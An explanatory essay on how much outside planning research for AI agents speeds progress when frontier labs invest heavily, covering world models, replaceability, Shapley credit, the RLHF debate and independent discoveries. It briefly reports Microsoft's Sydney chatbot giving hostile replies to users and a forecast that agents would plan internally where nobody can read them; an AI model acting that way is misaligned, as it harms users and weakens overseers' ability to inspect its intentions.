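# The Counterfactual Impact of Outside Planning Research When Frontier Labs Invest Heavily in Agents

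## What does it mean for outside planning research to make a difference?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Planning research tries to make agents better at weighing their options before they act. Universities, nonprofits and independent teams publish such research. The companies that train the most capable models work on the same problem with far larger budgets, and their staff can read what the outsiders publish. The longer those companies would have taken to find the same methods themselves, the more the outside work changes when capable agents arrive. Nobody can observe how long they would have taken, and people who argue about the research's impact often mean different things by "a difference".

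### Agents, planning and world models

Suppose a user reports that a program drops the last item of every list. Most coding agents handle such a report by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through a tool such as a file editor, and looking at the result. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) includes one short run of this kind, in which the agent opens a file, spots a wrong comparison operator, makes the first repair it comes up with, and runs the tests.

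A planning agent might first draft three repairs: change the comparison, add a dummy item to the end of each list, or replace the loop with a library function. It would work out which tests would pass and what other code would break under each repair, then compare the results before editing the file. Planning here means choosing a sequence of actions by comparing possible courses before or while acting. Some definitions require an agent to plan. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that can make plans and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. A looser definition of an agent is more useful for asking who improves planning, since a system that plans badly is still an agent.

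To compare repairs without making them, the agent has to predict. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action, so that an agent can test a plan without carrying it out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models for language agents, write it as a function:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = M(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state (the code as it stands), $a_t$ is a candidate action (apply the second repair and run the tests), and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted result (what the terminal would print). To plan with such a model, the agent proposes several actions, the world model simulates each one, and the agent takes the action whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) uses this cycle as a test.

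An agent can plan without a separate world model. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* announces a mode in which Google's coding agent can read and search the code but not change it, and proposes a strategy for the user to review. The language model does any forecasting itself. Having a world model also doesn't guarantee good plans, because the agent has to know when to consult it and how to interpret its output. Present agents fail at this, according to the title of *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026).

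In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system close to the bug-fixing example. They trained language models on records of agents running real code to predict what a command would print and which tests a finished repair would pass. Then they had an agent write eight repairs for each of 500 real software issues, scored every repair three times with the test-predicting model, and submitted the one with the best average. The share of issues solved rose from 55.0 to 68.2 percent. That gain probably overstates how well the method would work as a planner, because the scoring model also sees a correct reference repair, which nobody has for a bug that is still open. The step-by-step predictions were useful but far from perfect. When another agent received predicted output in place of real output, its success rate fell from 68.4 to 60.2 percent.

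### Who counts as outside

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An outside group is an academic, nonprofit or independent team without a frontier lab's compute or staff. Such a team can contribute without training a large model. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from its tools and the code that connects them to the model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding, and a few people can write that.

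Plenty of work sits awkwardly between the two. Sun and colleagues come from Renmin University of China and BOSS Zhipin, a recruitment company. That is a joint university–company paper, but the company is not a frontier lab, so the work is outside work. Had the co-authors worked at a frontier lab, that lab would have known the idea no later than the paper's readers did, and the publication could not have brought the idea to it any sooner. It makes sense to count such a paper as lab work, unless the university team clearly had the idea before the collaboration began. (It may still have reached *rival* labs early.)

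A well-funded start-up counts as outside if it builds agents on other companies' models. If it rents compute on a frontier lab's scale and hires researchers from frontier labs, it belongs with the labs, whether or not it has released a leading model, and its successes are not evidence of what a university group could achieve.

Researchers who use compute donated by a lab count as outside if they choose their own question and publish freely. But the lab may see their results early, and they might have no results without the donation. Milder dependence is easy to find. For example, Sun and colleagues trained their models from Qwen2.5, a model family that Alibaba had released. So the useful thought experiment is to remove the outside group's idea but keep the companies' models.

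### Whether, when and in what form

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a page by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside to resuscitate an injured person. The patient lives but suffers permanent spinal damage. The bystander visibly saved a life, but the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery, so the bystander's counterfactual impact was the spinal damage.

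People tend to confuse whether anyone else would ever have made a discovery with when they would have made it. Carl Shulman, in an essay for 80,000 Hours, argues that for most discoveries only the timing is in doubt. His example is Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose high-yield wheat helped end famines in South Asia. Others would eventually have bred such strains, he writes, so Borlaug made them available sooner. His impact was still enormous, because a few more years of hunger would have killed a great many people.

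The remaining question, which gets the least attention, is what form a capability takes. Shulman notes that without the new wheat, farmers would still have captured part of the gain by applying fertiliser and other methods. A lab that never reads about a planning method might also find a substitute. It might reach the same success rate by training its model to choose well in a single pass, with no list of candidate plans for a person to inspect. The outside method would then have made no difference to the number of tasks completed, but it would have changed how easily people can check what an agent intends.

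### A method published in March

Suppose a university group publishes a planning method on 1 March that a frontier lab would have found by itself on 1 September. The group's lead time, meaning how much earlier the idea arrives because of the group, is six months.

The speedup is a different quantity: the number of days by which a given level of AI capability arrives sooner because of the work. Say the lab's engineers need two months to build the method into an agent, whoever invented it. If they start in March, the improved agent is ready in May, where it would otherwise have been ready in November. If they overlook the paper until July, they gain only two months, and if they never read it they gain nothing. The method is also just one ingredient among many. If it adds as much as ten days of ordinary progress would, then between May and November agents run about ten days ahead of where they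 would have been, not six months ahead. After November the lab has the method in either history, and the only gain left is whatever it built with the head start. (Putting a figure such as ten days on a method takes a model of AI progress, with assumptions of its own.)

Gregor Mendel discovered his laws of heredity decades before anyone else, but his contemporaries neglected them until several other scientists rediscovered them. A contributor to the online discussion *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* concludes that Mendel got the priority but seems to have had little counterfactual impact.

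The example also assumes that the lab is the only other group looking for the method. But another university group might have published the same method in April without having seen the March paper.

| Missing from the world | Method first appears | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group | March | none |
| The March group | April | 1 month |
| The April group | March | none |
| Both groups | September | 6 months |

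The two groups' contributions add up to one month when measured separately, but to six when measured together. These are correct answers to different questions. A researcher deciding whether to publish needs the row for her own group, while anyone asking what outside research as a whole contributes needs the last row. Adding up the single-group figures would make the whole field look nearly irrelevant just because it has two good groups.

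The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, divides the six months between the groups so that their shares add up. It averages what each group adds over every order in which the groups could have joined. Here the March group gets 3.5 months and the April group 2.5. This may be a fair division of credit, but removing the March group would not cause a 3.5-month delay, and no row of the table shows one.

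The September date is given in the invented example. In practice, that date is the hard part to establish, and publication destroys the evidence because the lab's researchers stop looking once they read the March paper. Nobody then finds out whether they would have succeeded by September. The reference article *counterfactual reasoning* makes the general point that much uncertainty about what would otherwise have happened remains even after the event.

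### Why citations and adoption measure something else

The lead time leaves no record, and citation counts may be a poor substitute for it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) gives unusually clear evidence of what those counts track. It uses the Protein Data Bank, where biologists must deposit a protein's three-dimensional structure before a journal will publish it. The archive keeps each deposit secret until release, usually two to six months later. So if two teams deposit the same or a very similar structure before either becomes public, neither copied the other, and the runner-up would very likely have been first had the winner not existed. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

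In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited a structure on 27 March 2013 and a team at Leiden University followed on 3 April. Irvine's became public on 19 June and Leiden's on 21 August, so without the Irvine team, other biologists would have waited about 63 days longer. Over the next five years, the Irvine paper collected 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39. Nobody could work out the 63-day difference from those counts, because a paper on a structure that no one else would have solved for ten years might also have collected 52.

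Across all the races, runners-up received 21 percent fewer citations than winners, for work they had already finished on their own. High-reputation labs took 65 percent of the pair's citations when they beat a little-known lab, but little-known labs took only 46 percent when they beat a high-reputation one. Hill and Stein's explanation is that readers have limited attention and treat a lab's name as a guide to quality. Readers might well treat a small group that publishes on planning before a famous company the same way, though this is a guess based on another field. Rival protein structures are also close to interchangeable because each protein has one right answer, which isn't true of planning methods.

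Adoption shows at least that a lab found a method useful, but not how much longer the lab would otherwise have waited for it. Even if every frontier lab adopted the March method within a week, its lead over the April group would still be one month. A lab may also adopt a published method because it is free and documented, while its own version is half finished. On the other hand, labs can use an idea without citing it or telling anyone, so a method with few citations and no known users may have mattered a good deal.

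### Why the size of the effect matters

People worried about AI risk care about these dates because preparation takes time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, treats the deployment of the first lethal general AI as a hard deadline for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. On that view, anything that brings capable systems sooner, even slightly, leaves less time to make them safe. Conjecture rejects the defence that others would have done the same work shortly afterwards, partly because many small accelerations add up if every researcher reasons that way. The essay bases its argument on a hypothetical curve of progress rather than measurements, so it gives a reason to estimate the speedup but doesn't provide an estimate.

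Others count speed as a benefit. Malaria killed more than 781,000 people in 2009, and Shulman calculates that eradicating it one day sooner would save 2,139 lives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the economist Matt Clancy estimates that if a billion dollars a year made the world's science 10 percent more effective, it would produce about $2.5 trillion a year in social value, though he made up some of the figures for illustration. Neither calculation is about AI agents, but both treat progress arriving sooner, the kind of effect that worries Conjecture, as a gain. People who disagree about whether a ten-day speedup would be good can still check the same estimate and find the same mistakes in it.

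## What is the argument that frontier labs would get there anyway?

In the example of the planning method published in March, the paper's impact depended on the lab finding the same method by itself in September. People who think outside planning research makes little difference believe that labs would usually find a published method themselves soon after, and their argument applies to planning methods in general. Frontier labs badly want agents that plan well, and many capable people there already work on the problem. Adding a few researchers to a crowded problem speeds it up by less than their share of the headcount. The ideas are also not so strange that only one group would think of them. If all of this is true, an outside group that publishes a planning method has mostly saved the labs a short wait.

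The labs' incentives and staffing are the easiest parts of the argument to check, but a rich lab with thousands of employees can still miss an idea because none of them would think to try it.

### What the labs spend

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went on serving customers, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's analysis of the filing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the bill for training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models at $5.93 billion or more, which is roughly $33 million a day. The bill a year earlier was about $1.20 billion. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports on a start-up that builds practice tasks for agents and has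 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta insiders among its investors. The $40 million it raised would cover about 29 hours of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, including non-researchers, at the end of September, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company has also committed to $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030.

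These sums cover all of Anthropic's research, and planning is some unknown part of it. The company treats its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, while OpenAI has filed its accounts confidentially. Indirect signs suggest that agents get a good deal of the money. Labs increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. To train an agent this way, a lab needs an environment, which is a simulated workplace with a way to grade the result. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes a lab that wants better slide decks and pays a vendor for a copy of PowerPoint in which the model can practise, and for a grading rubric that consultants or designers helped write. For coding, vendors buy companies' code repositories, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes.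 American vendors sell Chinese labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments.

Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes an executive at Scale AI, a data company that works for DeepMind, Meta and Apple. He said more than half of Scale's training work involved reinforcement learning by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale sells this service and has reason to promote it. Still, the podcaster Dwarkesh gives a similar account of the labs' big research bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He says they train AIs on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments, hoping the AIs pick up general skills such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Outside planning researchers want agents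 to do nearly the same thing.

As for incentives, Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An AI that carries out research over days or weeks has to plan. Conjecture rejects the replaceability argument but gives some support to its starting point, complaining that venture capital, prestige and the hype around new models all pull people into capabilities work.

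The labs' interest in agents was less obvious in 2023. That year Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, considered what would follow if companies were spending billions on larger language models and only millions on agents built from them. An outside group could have far more effect in a field the labs neglect than in one where they invest heavily.

### How much one more team adds

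Suppose that $n$ equally good teams are looking for the same planning method. Each would need $T$ years on average if it searched alone, and each is as likely to succeed in one month as in any other. The first success then comes after $T/n$ years on average. Take one team away and the average wait grows by

$$\frac{T}{n-1} - \frac{T}{n} = \frac{T}{n(n-1)}$$

If $T$ is ten years, losing one of two teams adds five years to the expected wait, while losing one of twenty adds about ten days. The twentieth team is as good as the other nineteen and may well publish first, but without it another team would have published soon anyway.

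Extra teams probably add even less than this in practice, because they need the same scarce resources. Christiano thinks that the people who want to scale up AI as fast as possible already push hard enough to run short of compute, money and trained scientists. Nobody knows whether a new planning idea still helps a large model until someone tests it on one, and those tests compete for chips with a lab's other work. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. An outside team uses its own small supply of compute at first, but its idea has to compete for a lab's chips once the lab wants to test it at scale.

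The calculation also assumes that all twenty teams are pursuing the same approach. If nineteen are training agents on ever more tasks and only the outside team is working on learned world models, losing that team could delay a better world model by years. Diminishing returns apply to people who do similar work, so an outside group doing something different avoids them, unless the labs' staff would soon have turned to the same idea.

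### Whether the ideas are within reach

Christiano doubts that inventions such as language-model agents depended on any particular person, partly because several people came up with them independently. He also expects such general tricks to matter less in the end than the unglamorous work of fitting models to particular jobs, which the companies selling the products do anyway.

A lab also doesn't have to find the same idea as an outside group. If it can get good planning by training on more tasks, it doesn't need the group's explicit planning method. The optimists Dwarkesh describes expect more training to overcome the present deficits, as it overcame the supposedly fundamental problems of language processing.

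Dwarkesh himself thinks progress will be slower in some areas, such as using ordinary websites and applications. A lab can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository and let them all try the same repair, but it can't send them all through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Building clones of real applications takes a lot of labour. The Scale executive whom Kantrowitz quotes also sees fundamental limits on how well reinforcement learning carries over to unfamiliar situations. A world model that could stand in for the website would be valuable, but the labs can see that as well as anyone. These difficulties suggest that the labs' usual method may be slow, which would give an outsider more time to get there first, but they aren't evidence that the labs have overlooked world models.

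Conjecture warns researchers not to assume that what seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone. It argues that markets pick up good ideas quickly only when enough well-informed people compete to find them, and that there aren't many machine learning researchers at the cutting edge. This is a fair objection to assuming that labs would have thought of an idea just because they are rich, but its force depends on the idea. Having an agent draft several repairs and pick the best is simple enough that a competent engineer might try it unprompted, and it would be surprising if nobody at a frontier lab had. Labs might be less likely to come up with a new way of training a world model.

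### Christiano's version

Christiano's best-known statement of the argument is about safety research, which sometimes makes AI systems more capable as a side effect. He expects this side effect to be a small part of total progress because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, aren't trying to speed it up, and work on problems where extra effort brings diminishing returns. He allows that the details of a particular case could change this conclusion. In a separate exchange, he guessed that capabilities research as a whole accounts for less than 30 percent of what is bringing powerful AI closer, with the rest coming from sources such as better computing hardware, experience with products and a growing skilled workforce.

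Not all of this applies to outside planning research. The groups are small and the field is crowded, but the researchers are trying to make agents more capable, so Christiano's point about unfocused effort gives no reason to expect a successful planning paper to have a small effect.

He argued in 2023 that agents which work through steps people can follow are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, and that improving them might even be good on net. Yet he strongly discouraged anyone from improving agents for the sake of safety. He thought this was an ineffective way to improve safety, because capabilities researchers would already be seeking out and implementing the same improvements.

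### Would anyone else have built RLHF?

The best-documented test of the replaceability argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than planning. In RLHF, people compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on this at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, hoping that a working version of the simple method would let researchers move on to its deeper problems. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, and some people who worry about AI risk hold the early work partly responsible for the commercial race that followed.

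Christiano replied in early 2023 that someone was bound to do RLHF. He said his team took it up before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done so once it did. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman was a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after the success of GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, and Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. If nobody had adopted RLHF, Christiano thought the most likely reason would be that a cruder method worked just as well.

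Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT appeared. He didn't count Anthropic's, because many of the same people had moved there from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, from June 2020 to November 2022, which helps his case. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had made large improvements in between, including an earlier model trained to follow instructions. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case either. Schulman cared about safety, and Habryka thought he would have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka would have found RLHF teams at organisations without ties to Christiano more convincing.

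Independent teams would be better evidence, but their absence is hard to interpret. Geoffrey Irving, who built up OpenAI's team for training language models on human feedback, later left for DeepMind, so an RLHF team there would hardly have counted as independent. More importantly, every lab could read what OpenAI had published, so none had a reason to invent a method it could copy whenever it needed to. Habryka would have seen no independent teams whether the other labs were two months or five years from having the idea themselves.

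The two men also disagreed about what companies would have used instead of RLHF. The obvious substitute was to train a model on good examples of the answers people want. OpenAI had released a model trained roughly this way, followed by one trained with RLHF, and Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies. Relying on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, he concluded that the next-best method gave a product too unruly to sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job, because Sydney often repeated itself in a way that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Gwern added that ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when users set out to abuse it, so two models with modestly different scores could differ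 greatly in commercial value. That seems right, but Sydney was only one chatbot and the participants had to guess how it was trained, so its bad behavior doesn't show how well the substitute could have worked.

RLHF is an imperfect guide to planning in other ways. It came from inside a frontier lab, so it can't show whether outsiders reach such ideas first. It also dates from before ChatGPT, when, as Conjecture itself observes, machine learning researchers faced little market pressure. That pressure is much greater now, so even if Habryka is right that other labs were slow to build RLHF, they would probably be quicker to find a useful planning method in 2026.

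### Sooner is still a difference

One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had either made no difference, because others would have built it anyway, or made AI more capable and the world more dangerous. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or in a different way does make a difference, and that in most of science and engineering this is the main kind of effect anything has. By the critic's reasoning, nobody who scaled up language models made a difference either, since someone would have done it eventually. Christiano also rejected the second half of the argument, because the harm from making AI more capable still has to be weighed against the benefits.

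Someone who thinks every lost day of preparation is dangerous can accept that the labs would have found a method and still object to publishing it, because publication could make it available sooner. A defender of the argument has to add that the labs would have found it soon anyway, which depends on who else was searching and how close they were.

### The safety benefits may be replaceable too

Christiano argues that the early work on RLHF was beneficial because researchers had to build the simple method before they could study how it fails, and because more ambitious safety schemes use the same technical parts. One such scheme is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. But if a commercial team would soon have built RLHF, it would also have supplied those parts. Anyone who discounts the harm of research because others would have done it should also discount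 its benefits.

The two discounts needn't be equal. The hypothetical planning method appeared six months early but put agents only about ten days ahead, while safety researchers could have used the whole six months to study its failures. That extra time matters only if researchers have something useful to do with it, and Christiano concedes that this is the weakest point in the case for his own early work. He had expected the follow-up research to produce interesting results on fairly small language models, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of it didn't work well on GPT-3 and only began to work later. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent the intervening years on methods better suited to small models.

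Groups that publish planning methods face the same difficulty. Suppose a group defends its method on the grounds that the agent writes out its candidate plans, where people can inspect them. If a lab would have built the same kind of agent a month later, the group has brought both the readable plans and the extra capability forward by a month. The benefit is greater if the lab would otherwise have built something harder to inspect. Habryka predicted in 2023 that labs would do this instead, training agents end to end on complicated environments and letting them do more of their planning internally, where nobody can read it. Christiano thought that agents trained this way would keep using steps that people could at least superficially follow.

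The labs' spending on environments since then fits Habryka's forecast about how they would train agents, though it doesn't show how readable the agents' plans are. If he is also right about readability, an outside method with readable plans is harder to replace. But the labs may be less willing to use it, because their own agents would already plan well enough.

### If every group counts on another

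Conjecture's complaint that small accelerations add up is easiest to see with two groups. Suppose A and B would each find a certain planning idea alone, by the same date, and nobody else ever would. If either group gives up, the other still finds the idea by that date, but if both give up, it is never found. Each group can truthfully claim that its own work makes no difference, even though the idea exists only because of the two of them.

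The Shapley value, which shared out the months between the March and April groups, gives each group half the credit here. Add the groups one at a time. In the order A then B, group A contributes the whole idea and B contributes nothing. In the order B then A, these contributions are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_A = \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

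If group A withdraws alone, nothing is lost because the other group still produces the idea, but if a funder cancels both groups at once, the whole idea is lost. Splitting the credit between the groups would be a sensible way to divide a prize, but it doesn't measure either of these effects.

Real groups can't be certain that another will succeed, and this matters when there are many of them. Suppose ten groups each have a 30 percent chance of finding an idea independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 percent, compared with about 96 percent for nine groups, so each group can say that it adds only about one percentage point. If all ten decide for that reason not to worry about what they publish, together they will make the idea nearly certain to appear. The same reasoning can also mislead groups that hope to do good, because a useful safety project won't get done if each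 group leaves it to the others.

Now add a frontier lab that would also have found the idea alone, by the same date.

| Who would find the idea alone | A withdraws | A and B both withdraw | Combined Shapley share of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no change | idea never appears | 100% |
| A, B and a lab | no change | no change | 67% |

With the lab present, the Shapley value gives the two outside groups two thirds of the credit for a result that would have happened without either of them. Anyone who read it as a measure of impact would wrongly conclude that outside research was responsible for most of the result.

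The replaceability argument is strongest in this last case, because the lab has customers and rivals and will keep trying to improve its agents whatever A and B decide. The argument is weaker when one frontier lab makes it about another. Each may be racing partly because it expects the other to race, so if one slowed down, the other might too.

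## How often have planning ideas been found independently?

In the last example of the replaceability argument, groups A and B and a frontier lab would each have found the same idea alone. The best evidence that this happens with real groups is independent discovery, where two or more groups find the same idea without learning it from each other. If an outside group and a lab find an idea independently within a few weeks of each other, the outside group's lead time was a few weeks at most.

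### Step-by-step prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It falls short of planning because the model follows one line of reasoning and never compares alternatives, but later planning methods grew out of it. It helps because smaller steps are easier to get right, and small improvements on each step can greatly improve the overall result. A model that gets each of five steps right 90 percent of the time solves the whole problem about 59 percent of the time, but at 99 percent per step it solves the problem about 95 percent of the time.

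*NN Inner Monologue*, a page on Gwern's website, dates the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to July 2020. Early users of GPT-3, some of them playing the text adventure AI Dungeon 2, noticed that the model failed most multiplication problems but could solve them if the user wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. The research collective EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered the technique, and a Google team published it under its current name in January 2022.

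*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt. This raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 18 to 57 percent, just above the previous record of 55. Three of the researchers wrote their own versions of the examples, and every version beat ordinary prompting by a wide margin. The wording evidently didn't need to be clever, so anyone who tried the idea on a large enough model would probably have noticed the gain.

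There were fewer independent discoveries than this history suggests. *Autonomous Tree-search Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) lists Maarten Bosma in its references as an author of the 2021 "scratchpads" paper, one of the rediscoveries, and he also worked on the Google chain-of-thought paper by Wei and colleagues. Wei and colleagues also credited older work, including a 2017 paper that trained a model from scratch to write out its reasoning. In the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, OpenAI fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, so at least one frontier lab was already using written-out steps in training before Google published the prompting version.

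Conjecture cites this history as a case where an idea's slow spread held back progress. It says that the idea stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years (July 2020 to January 2022 is 18 months), and that labs made large gains once it became public and they began training models to reason in steps. Conjecture adds that more impressive models attract customers and investment, and that the effects compound more the earlier the money arrives.

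Christiano doubts that AI Dungeon was the source. He says that anyone who wants a model to do mathematics would try writing out the steps, and that people inside the labs had discussed it many times. He thinks the method became popular around the time of PaLM because models had become good enough to use it, and that the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI arrives. He also questions how much the labs gained, since as far as he knew neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's coding model Codex relied on this kind of training. Conjecture answered that PaLM did, and that nobody in the discussion knew what OpenAI had used for ChatGPT.

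The Google results support part of Christiano's account. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without it. But GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was available in July 2020. Wei and colleagues tested a later version, which they presumed OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so their results don't show what the 2020 model could do.

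Someone at OpenAI could test this by giving the original GPT-3 the eight worked examples and running it on GSM8K. A large gain would mean the method was usable 18 months before Google published it, as Conjecture's argument requires, while a small gain would mean the models weren't ready. Dated messages and experiment logs from Google and OpenAI would settle the other half of the dispute by showing whether researchers there were trying the method in 2020. If they were, its slow public spread can't have held them back much.

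Conjecture also says that people kept the idea from spreading, whereas *NN Inner Monologue* describes wide discussion among GPT-3 enthusiasts, including on Gwern's own site. Conjecture cites Gwern's comments elsewhere for its version, so the two accounts aren't independent. If the enthusiasts did discuss the idea openly, any lab that missed it wasn't paying attention.

The users who made the discovery probably made little difference, whichever account is right. If Conjecture is right, their idea took a long time to reach the labs, and if Christiano is right, the labs already had it. Conjecture and Christiano disagree mainly about what would have happened if someone had written Google's paper in 2020.

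### Three tree searches in nine days

In May 2023, three teams posted papers on letting a language model search over its own reasoning steps. *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) appeared on 15 May, and *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 17 May. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Reasoning via Planning, or RAP, on 24 May.

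The Game of 24, one of the tests that Yao and colleagues used, shows how such a search works. The player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then judges whether each set of remaining numbers can make 24, rating it "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the five best sets, asks the model for the next step from each, and repeats until one number is left. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 4 percent of a set of hard games with chain-of-thought prompting and 74 percent with this search.

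Long's program fills in a Sudoku grid. The language model proposes a few more cells, a checker tests them against the rules, and a controller goes back to an earlier grid if the new one is invalid or the search gets stuck.

In RAP, the language model also acts as a world model. In a task about stacking blocks, one prompt asks it for possible moves and another asks what the stacks would look like after each move. The program chooses which branch to explore by Monte Carlo tree search, an academic invention that spends more simulations on promising branches. At state $s$ it picks the action

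$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}\,\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward for action $a$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the current state, and $N(c(s,a))$ is the number of visits to the state that the action leads to. The second term is large for actions the program has rarely tried, and $w$ sets the weight of that term. With this method, Meta's LLaMA-33B model solved 64 percent of block problems that needed two, four or six steps, while chain-of-thought prompting failed on almost all of them.

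| | Long | Yao and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | 15 May 2023 | 17 May 2023 | 24 May 2023 |
| Based at | Theta Labs, a company in San Jose | Princeton and Google DeepMind | UC San Diego, University of Florida and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi |
| Who or what judges a partial solution | separate checker | the language model | the language model, plus rules for the task |
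| Search | step forward, go back when stuck | breadth-first or depth-first | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Separate prediction of each new state | no | no | yes |

All three use a language model to extend a tree of partial solutions and a program to search it. Two also use the model's judgement to decide which branches to keep. Only RAP has a world model. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey, still credits RAP with introducing the use of one model both to choose actions and to predict their results.

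The papers look independent. Yao and colleagues ran their experiments between 5 and 16 May, so they had begun before Long's paper appeared. They don't cite Long, and he mentions neither of the other teams in his review of related work. Yao's and Hao's teams each describe the other's work as concurrent. Since Yao's paper came out a week before Hao's, Yao's team must have added the comment on RAP in a revision.

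Without Long, the shared core would have been published two days later. Without both Long and Hao's team, the delay would still have been two days, provided the Princeton–DeepMind paper counts as lab work. If the Princeton researchers already had the idea before the collaboration, all three papers came from outside, and we can't tell from them how long a lab would have taken by itself. The two-day figure doesn't apply to RAP's world model, which neither of the other papers contained.

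The main idea wasn't entirely new either. CoRe, a 2022 system that both Yao's and Hao's teams cite, had already used Monte Carlo tree search with models fine-tuned to solve word problems.

### Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero

On 23 May 2017, three researchers at University College London (UCL) posted a way of training game-playing programs that they called expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. Their program has a slow expert, which is a tree search, and a fast apprentice, which is a neural network. Each makes the other better:

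1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions.
2. The expert studies each position by running thousands of simulated games, and records how many it devoted to each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those shares from the position alone.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to examine first, and the cycle starts again.

In the third step, training minimises

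$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $n(s,a)/n(s)$ is the share of simulations that the expert gave to move $a$ in position $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the apprentice assigns to the move. In one test, a search guided by an apprentice won 97 percent of its games against the same search without one. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search won only 56 percent. The final program started with no knowledge of good play and beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion.

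DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, appeared in *Nature* that October, about five months later. It runs the same cycle, in which a search improves on a network's choices, the network learns to match how the search divided its simulations, and the improved network guides the next search. Each system also uses a single network with two outputs, one for choosing moves and one for estimating who will win.

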